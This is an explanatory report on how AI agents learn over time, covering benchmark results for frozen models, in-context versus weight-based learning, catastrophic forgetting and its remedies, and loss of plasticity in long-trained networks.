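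Five models with frozen weights worked on the tasks for a total of about 38,000 hours, including some longer runs. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. The exponent β sets how sharply the score rises around that time. If t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, for example, the agent reaches half its ceiling after 3 hours, three-quarters after 9 and nine-tenths after 27. The curve is smooth only because it averages many tasks, and progress on individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

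Among leading models released since September 2025, learning speed roughly doubled every three months. The improvement came from new frozen models that were better at learning from feedback, since no model's weights changed during the work.

An agent's best score so far can't fall, so it would tend to rise over time even if the agent only kept guessing. The ByteDance team therefore compared continuous runs with independent restarts. The continuous runs did better, so the agents were making some use of their experience. But they were learning about one task at a time, which is a narrower test than Patel's editor, who gets better at a whole job.

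### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests whether models get better at a difficult task when they repeat it. The task is to play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and the part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives.

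In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs of a board game. The models could take notes, and they were told that only the last fifth of the games counted. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert human achieved.

One reason was that the models kept making the same tactical mistake. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. The models also tried few of the 32 broad types of starting deck, even though the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide written by an experienced player,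 they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

The July result was out of date by October 7, when Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the card lets a player bypass much of the game's strategy, including managing damage and travel. Earlier models had used it, but not to its full potential. The best player in Epoch AI's human study had used it too, so exploiting it was a legitimate discovery. But Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than finding one trick.

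Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card. Astra's published score now comes from games played without the card. Epoch AI says that since Astra's release, leading models have on average performed better than the median human, and occasionally as well as the best human.

A newer model may start out better, so a high score doesn't show that practice helped. Epoch AI therefore also compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and has to do its best at once. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Five objectives are almost a quarter of the total, and more than the earlier models gained from the original strategy guide.

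The test may also underestimate what these agents could learn. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI in July, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is measuring. But an employer could tell its agents to do this every night.

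### Games without instructions

Astra did even better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two programs that run the model. With the standard program, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other program preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long sessions.

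| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The weights are the same throughout the table. At low effort, changing what the model could remember raised its score by 80 points. The runs with preserved reasoning also cost less, since they used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games that both versions solved.

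Astra also needed little practice. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The human comparison group came from about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. When Astra kept notes, it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

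These games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. But they show that a frozen model can learn something new faster than most people when the task is small enough. Keeping what it learned and using it in the next task is harder.

### Context and weights compared

Unlike these tests, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 17, 2026) compares learning in context with learning in the weights. It tests one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a software library, handling files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. In each setting, the model worked through the tasks in random order, making 16 attempts at each. Its score counted only attempts made before it had learned anything from that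 task.

Some versions kept earlier attempts in their context. Others trained a small set of additional weights after each round of attempts, using either reinforcement learning or self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the answers it would give with hindsight.

| How the agent learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Weights only, self-distillation | 27.1% |
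| Weights only, reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context only (best version) | 49.4% |
| Context and reinforcement learning (best version) | 51.6% |

Context alone gained 20.6 points, while the best combination gained 22.8. The 2.2-point difference is uncertain because the combination beat context alone in only 13 or 14 of 20 comparisons. Self-distillation made some results worse, including success with the file apps, which fell from 57.7 to 44.8 percent.

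Reinforcement learning did correct a bad habit, however. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking things up because it already knew the environment. But it also stopped checking its work, and in the database tasks it increasingly submitted an answer without running a single test query. The tax assistant might likewise learn where a firm keeps its receipts and then stop opening the ones for the current client. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the agent resumed checking while still skipping the unnecessary lookups.

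The results may not hold for long jobs. Each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, and on the longest, the database tasks, reinforcement learning alone did very slightly better than context alone. As a job goes on, old and new experience have to share the limited space in the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which weight updates beat learning in context on a task that involved following adversarial instructions. In addition, an automatic grader scored every attempt, and the tax assistant could not count on having one.

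### Who gains the advantage?

An operator whose agent forgets everything after each task is already at a disadvantage. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, such an agent completed about 29% of tasks, while one that remembered earlier work completed 49%. An agent can gain this advantage with frozen weights, so competition has so far favored agents that learn but given operators much less reason to change the weights during use.

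The rapid improvement of new models gives operators a strong reason to replace old ones. In *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, Chen (2026) found that leading models, which months earlier could barely win this card game, now win more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. Those gains came from new releases. If the trend in *EdgeBench* continued for a year, learning speed would double four times, making a model a year newer about sixteen times as fast at learning. An operator that kept its old model would find that hard to match, even if it diligently updated its notes.

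Who benefits depends on where the learning is stored. Cursor releases Composer's updates to all its users, so when a firm's programmers correct Composer's mistakes, they also improve the tool for competitors that use it. Cursor keeps the improved model and can charge every user for it. It is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would let a firm keep more of the benefit, though Cursor would presumably still hold the weights.

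Customers can own the notes and give them to another developer's model, which would weaken Patel's prediction that learning will tie customers to one supplier. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better with its hidden reasoning preserved than with notes it could write. Customers can't read that reasoning or give it to a competing model, so a developer could tie customers to its models without updating the weights.

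Frozen weights could become a bigger handicap in jobs that take months, where an agent gains more experience than fits in its context and some of it is hard to put into notes. These benchmarks can't yet show whether that happens. The longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted 72 hours, while Patel's standard is an AI video editor that has had six months to learn the job.

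## Why does learning new things make neural networks forget old ones?

An agent whose experience outgrows its context could store some of that experience in its weights. But training a neural network on new material often damages abilities it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, such as 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. Once it knew them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds, it got only 20 percent of the add-one sums right. After five more rounds it got 1 percent right, and by the fifteenth it got none. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts this with an older experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first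 pairs only gradually.

Every answer the network gave depended on the same weights. Training on the twos adjusted those weights only to reduce errors on the twos, so nothing stopped it from increasing errors on the ones. French points out that shared weights also allow a network to generalize. A lookup table keeps its old entries when someone adds a new one, but it can't answer a question that isn't in the table.

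The old knowledge sometimes remains in the network. Some early networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, though others could not. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a similar finding that fine-tuning can distort how a language model infers which task it has been given without erasing its ability to do that task.

### A network with one weight

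Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its loss, or error, is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. After training on A, w is 1 and the loss on A is zero. Training on B alone then moves w to 3, which brings the loss on B to zero but raises the loss on A to 4.

To protect A, a developer can add a penalty for moving w away from 1, and train the network to minimize

(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²

λ sets how much the old task matters. The total loss is lowest at w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, w is 2 and the loss is 1 on each task. With λ = 3, w is 1.5, and the loss is 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. No value of w solves both tasks, so the developer has to trade stability (keeping what the network knows) against plasticity (its ability to learn).

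Sometimes the network should forget. When the tax assistant learns this year's tax rate (B), its default answer should switch completely from last year's rate (A). But when it learns about rental income (B), it still needs what it learned about farm income (A).

A second weight can remove the conflict. Let the loss on B be (w + v − 3)², where v starts at zero and has no effect on A. Then w = 1 and v = 2 solve both tasks. Ordinary training on B doesn't find this solution, because it moves both weights equally, to w = 2 and v = 1, which leaves a loss of 1 on A. With the penalty added, the total loss is lowest at w = 1 and v = 2 for any λ above zero. Spare capacity makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but training must also include something that preserves the old task.

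Marek, Cho and colleagues found the same in tiny language models (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026). They trained one on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with a penalty that discouraged changes to what they already knew. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity left, so its English got worse as its Spanish improved.

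To keep running costs low, developers often train a small model for a very long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. This leaves the model little room to learn anything new.

### Replaying old material

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the one-weight example, replay adds A's loss back into the total, which has the same effect as the penalty.

Replay requires storage and extra training. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that a model has to rehearse more and more material as it gains experience. Leading models are also trained in several stages, and a developer would have to preserve what the model learned in each one.

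A language model can produce its own replay data, however, by generating text that resembles its training data. Before training a model on a new task, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of it and used the copy to generate text. During training, they penalized the model if its predictions on this text differed from the copy's. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

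A model with 2 million weights learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary training, but it forgot nothing with self-generated replay.

The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, as it learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model wrote passages that looked like its original training data, including the start of a clinical trial report. Using these passages as replay data almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

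Self-generated replay requires no stored examples, but the developer has to generate the text and run the frozen copy on it. Faster training offsets part of this extra computation. Without replay, the developer can limit forgetting by lowering the learning rate, which makes the adjustment at each step smaller, but halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

### Protecting the weights that matter

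Elastic weight consolidation keeps a record of which weights an old task depends on, so it doesn't need the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind. After the network learns task A, the method saves each weight's value, θ*_A,i, and an estimate of its importance, Fᵢ. Training on task B then minimizes

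L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

Each term in the sum acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, with Fᵢ as the stiffness. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the network's output probabilities on task A. Near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of the loss, but calculating it requires only first derivatives, which takes much less computation.

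In the one-weight example, the second derivative of (w − 1)² is 2, so the penalty is (λ/2) × 2 × (w − 1)², or λ(w − 1)² as before. In the two-weight version, v has no effect on A, so its Fisher information is zero and it can move freely.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. When every weight was held in place equally firmly, the network remembered the first task fairly well but couldn't properly learn the second. When Fisher information determined how firmly each weight was held, the network learned both. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10. Agents trained the ordinary way never scored above 1, because they could play only one game well at a time, while agents with elastic weight consolidation learned several.

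The method stores two extra numbers for every weight. Its approximation treats each weight separately and is accurate only near the old solution, so the method may work less well after many large updates.

### Adding somewhere new to store things

Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small added module. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which corrects a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights. A rank-8 LoRA module for it has two matrices of 32,000 weights each, for a total of 64,000, or 0.4 percent as many.

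The tax assistant's operator could train one module for farmers and another for landlords. Neither could overwrite the other, and switching both off would restore the original model. But the number of modules grows with the number of tasks, and the system has to choose the right one for each question. A module that stays on all the time also changes the model's answers to unrelated questions.

A small module also can't hold much. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. In one test, on mathematics, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

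Lin and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, instead replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a million memory slots and updated only a small fraction of them at a time. The model uses only a few dozen to about a hundred slots for each token. For each new fact, the method gives high scores to slots that the model uses often for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. Search engines use a similar score to find the words that distinguish a document. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

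They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and measured how much its score fell on a separate set of questions.

| Method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| Updating all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

Choosing the right slots was essential, because updating every slot a fact used still caused catastrophic forgetting. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the memory holds about a billion weights, twenty times as many as the layer it replaced, and the model with the memory knew more to begin with. This version also needs its memory from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting.

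### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them substantially.

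Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning settles on ones the model was already likely to give. In one of their experiments, a network sees a handwritten digit and has to answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that for some even digit, the network gives "4" a probability of 40 percent, "8" 20 percent, and odd digits the other 40 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it would tend toward 67 percent for "4" and 33 percent for "8", the same two-to-one ratio as before. Supervised fine-tuning on labels that happen to be "8" would push "8" to 100 percent.

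Both results are perfectly accurate, but the second moves the network further from its old answers. The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, in the first case and ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while no measure of how far the weights moved explained more than 58 percent. In the language models, the divergence explained 71 percent. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The reduced forgetting therefore came from the answers used in training, and reinforcement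 learning was one way to get such answers.

Later studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, but they disagree about why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits training on the model's own answers, and finds that collecting fresh ones at the start of each pass through the data is often sufficient to limit forgetting. Answers collected only once, from the original model, led to severe forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift. In its small experiments, two models' outputs had drifted by almost exactly the same amount, but one model kept 83 percent of its earlier performance and the other kept 95.

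*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) raises the more serious objection that earlier comparisons changed several things at once. When it varied those things separately, in models learning from a stronger model, forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models trained by reinforcement learning forgot little, but only when they were large, already trained on broad data and updated through LoRA. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

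Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often nobody can supply one. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) offer a way to learn from written examples instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then adjusts the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. This trains the information in the expert's answer into the student's weights, but through wording the model would naturally use.

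A 7-billion-weight model learned three skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The researchers also taught it about natural disasters in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. It answered 89 percent of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 91 percent when the original model had the right article in its context. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, the figures were 98, 80 and 100 percent, respectively.

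This training took about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which wasn't good enough at learning from its context to be a useful teacher. The method also depends on having good examples. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' test of agents, self-distillation using hindsight about the model's own attempts lowered average success.

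### Do larger models forget less?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models forget less. Marek and colleagues compared models that predicted text equally well before fine-tuning, and the larger ones forgot less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forgot much less than one with half a billion weights. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness when fine-tuning moved them away from the original model.

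An earlier study by Luo and colleagues found instead that forgetting got worse as models grew. A larger model usually performs better to begin with, so its performance can drop further and still end up higher than a smaller model's. A large model that has trained for long enough can also have as little spare capacity as a small one.

Forgetting also depends on the new data. The translation study found that models forgot more when they were fine-tuned on more data, and *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that models forgot more when the new data was very different from the original training data. In those cases, mixing in some of the original data helped most.

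### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), mainly at Apple, ran the best test of keeping a model current by updating its weights. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 114 monthly collections of web pages, in order from May 2013 to July 2024. After each month, they tested the model on pages from every month.

For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the data up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs roughly two years apart. The table shows how much higher or lower each method's perplexity was than the last model's, which trained on every month's data. Lower is better.

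| Method | On earlier months | On the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | +8.5% | −1.1% |
| New data with elastic weight consolidation | +5.7% | +1.1% |
| Half new data, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half replay, with a learning rate that falls over the years | −0.2% | +1.6% |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% |

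Training only on new data kept the model current but caused the most forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the forgetting somewhat. Training on half old and half new data, with a falling learning rate, worked about as well on old pages as retraining every two years and used 2.6 times less computing. It also worked better on new pages, partly because the retrained models went up to two years between updates. Given the same amount of text, a model trained from scratch still did better than a continually trained one.

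The right amount of replay depended on how fast a subject changed. Replay helped on questions about mathematics. On documentation for the PyTorch library, a training mix that was half replay raised perplexity for the current version by about 3 percent, and a mix with equal amounts from every month raised it by about 13 percent. PyTorch came out in 2016, so much of the replayed text was older than the library. No method matched retraining on every test.

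An operator could apply the same distinction to the tax assistant by replaying a lot of old material on how to read a statute and very little on last year's rates.

### When the old data is gone

Li and colleagues could replay any page, but an agent that learns from its customers' files may have to delete them afterwards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. Their model learned 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without keeping old examples or being told which set a question came from. They ran the test on random pairs of symbols, invented facts and real questions that the model couldn't already answer.

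After the last set, a model with ordinary fine-tuning could answer only 1.2 percent of all the questions it had studied. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1 percent. Starting from 90 combinations of remedies, the researchers dropped about half after 10 sets, then again after 20 and 50. The best method reached 34.9 percent by combining four remedies:

- Replay of text the model generated itself
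- A penalty for changing the previous version's predictions on the new questions
- Protection for important weights
- A new LoRA module for each set, merged into the main weights before the next set began

Even with this method, the model could not answer about two-thirds of the questions. Memorizing unrelated facts is an especially hard test because learning one doesn't help a network learn another, but a client's account numbers and filing history are facts of this kind.

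Limiting how far the weights can move doesn't prevent forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines each weight to a small interval while a model learns four sets of 500 facts. Recall of the first set fell from 51 to 16 percent as the model learned the other three, and each update left less room for the next.

These results favor large developers, which can keep their old training data and replay it. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer are a commercial example, but its published results don't show how much the model retains after hundreds of updates. TiC-LM provides the strongest evidence over a long series of updates, but its model had only 3 billion weights. An operator that wants an agent to remember thousands of separate facts for years can store them more reliably in a file than in the model's weights.

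## Why do networks that keep training lose the ability to learn?

A network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it differs from catastrophic forgetting. A tax assistant that loses plasticity may still answer old questions well, but it learns each year's new rules less well than it learned the previous year's. Eventually a new network with random weights might learn them better.

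### Thousands of tasks in a row

Psychologists noticed the effect in small networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Rich Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrates it most thoroughly with modern methods.

They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into a series of small tasks. In each task, a network had to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 others, and then gave it a new pair. The later pairs were no harder than the earlier ones, so any decline had to come from the network.

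The network was up to 88 percent accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels, and at some learning rates it did worse.

Another test introduced a network to 100 kinds of object, five at a time. The network kept training on the old kinds too, so it had little opportunity to forget them. With up to 40 kinds, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 kinds its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

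The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor. The robot learned well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse. Forgetting contributed to the decline, since the robot lost a good way of walking as well as the ability to relearn one.

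Several popular training methods made the problem worse in a test of 800 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Adam, a very common method for adjusting weights, was the worst. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, also increased the loss of plasticity. Penalizing large weights reduced it. Bigger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some. Networks also lost plasticity when the data changed gradually. In a simpler test where the inputs changed one bit at a time, errors rose with all six activation functions the researchers tried.

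### Four suspects

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function to the total. The most common function in these experiments, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 2) and x is always between 0 and 1. Its output is always zero, even if the weight on x or the 2 changes slightly, so training gets no signal about which change would help, and the unit is called dead. In one version of the scrambled-digit test, up to 25 percent of units died over the 800 tasks, and with Adam about 60 percent did.

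*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) points out that a unit can also fail in the opposite way, when its total is positive for every input. ReLU then never changes the total, so the unit adds nothing that a linear network couldn't compute.

Weights also tend to grow during long training, and large weights can take longer to change. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, moving a weight from 0.1 to −0.1 takes about 200 steps, while moving it from 10 to −10 takes about 20,000.

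A third change is that units become more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's output varies:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is direction k's share of the total. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

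The last possible cause is a change in the loss surface, a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the network's error. Training adjusts the weights to move downhill. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) estimated the number of directions in which this landscape curves at the start of each new task, and found that it fell as networks lost plasticity. In the directions that had gone flat, moving the weights did not change the error on the new examples, so training left the weights where they were.

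### Changing one thing at a time

These changes often happen together, so measuring them can't show which ones cause the loss of plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues tested one of them, falling rank, by adding a penalty that kept the rank high, and the network still lost plasticity. In another of their tests, the rank fell but the network learned as well as before, so low rank can't be the whole explanation.

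The evidence on weight growth is mixed. A penalty on large weights helped Dohare and colleagues' networks even though units kept becoming inactive and the rank kept falling, which suggests that weight size itself matters. But when Robine and colleagues compared eight methods on the 100 kinds of object, the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights. Inactive units no longer learn, so the penalty shrinks their weights and no learning offsets it.

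Robine and colleagues also produced the best evidence that inactive units harm learning. They gave each unit an adjustable offset, which rises if the unit is active for too few inputs and falls if it is active for too many. When the target was for each unit to be active for half the inputs, their networks did better on the 100 kinds of object than networks retrained from scratch at every stage. Adjusting the offset does not change the weights, so this is a fairly direct test, although it also corrects units that are always active.

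Nobody has isolated the effect of the loss surface in the same way. The penalties that preserve plasticity also preserve curvature, but they change many other things in the network.

The loss of learning ability may have no single cause. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that each of several suspected causes, including weight size and rank, could be associated with better learning in some problems and worse learning in others. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that several mechanisms cause the loss independently, so it can still occur when only one is blocked. Blocking several at once made the loss negligible in a variety of artificial tests.

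### Restarting a few units at a time

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but occasionally replaces a unit with a fresh one. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change.

To choose the unit, the algorithm keeps a running score of how much each one contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

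Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.02 contributes 2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.06, despite its larger output.

After each training step, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. It updates each unit's score and age.
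2. It exempts units below a certain age, such as 1,000 steps. New units start with a score of zero, so the algorithm would otherwise replace them at once.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of older units to a running count. When the count passes one, it selects the older unit with the lowest score.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

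In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of one in 100,000, this replaces a unit about every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's answers until training changes those weights.

The main alternatives restart everything or adjust every weight a little.

| Remedy | What it does | Results in Dohare and colleagues' tests | Main drawback |
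|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Pulls every weight toward zero | Kept improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks | A pull strong enough to keep the robot from declining also kept it from finding better ways to walk |
| Shrink and Perturb | Pulls every weight toward zero and adds random noise | Almost no loss on scrambled digits, some loss on the 100 kinds of object | Too much noise makes the loss worse, and too little has no effect |
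| Continual backpropagation | Restarts the least useful units | Best on ImageNet, and no loss on the 100 kinds of object | Judges usefulness only on current data |
| Full reset | Gives every weight a new random value | Almost as accurate as continual backpropagation on ImageNet | Discards everything the network has learned |

Training after a full reset is also slow. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, while a network trained from scratch took about 125.

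Dohare and colleagues' own network kept learning on ImageNet with L2 regularization, which has no random component. Their conclusion that sustained deep learning "requires a random, non-gradient component", meaning something like these restarts, is therefore too strong. Robine and colleagues reran two of the tests and found that L2 regularization with a common form of normalization also kept plasticity high on ImageNet. On the 100 kinds of object, continual backpropagation again matched retraining from scratch, but a penalty that pulls weights toward their initial values did better. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) had proposed that penalty on the grounds that a network is very plastic when it starts out.

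### Do language models lose plasticity?

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. One of them, Hernandez-Garcia, later led a study of smaller language models at the AI company Zyphra, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The team used eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with new text.

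After each cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell. At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, because what they had learned from other languages helped. But all eight models eventually got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. The changes were small, typically a few percent or less while the larger models were still improving.

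The start of the decline roughly followed a formula:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model trains on before its ability to learn starts to decline. Doubling the number of weights lets a model train on about 77 percent more tokens before the decline starts. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

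That is far larger than any model in the study, but the formula's prediction fits separate evidence. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), models with 1 billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if their original training had gone beyond about 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion, and the formula predicts one only from about 9 trillion.

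For 100 billion weights, the formula gives a limit of about 81 trillion tokens. That figure is unreliable because the largest model used to derive the formula was some 300 times smaller, but it suggests that the biggest models are far from the limit. Small models may reach it, since the formula's limit for a billion weights is 1,800 tokens per weight, and developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

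Three of the Zyphra models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages instead of switching between them, so ordinary pretraining can have this effect if it lasts long enough. The usual explanations didn't account for the loss here either. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer were almost inactive, but a 12-million-weight model got steadily worse at learning even though its share of inactive units stopped rising.

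A larger model has so far shown little sign of the problem in realistic use. After 114 monthly updates, each using only new data, Li and colleagues' model with 3 billion weights still predicted the latest web pages slightly better than a model trained from scratch. This comparison didn't test plasticity directly, but a severe loss should have been visible.

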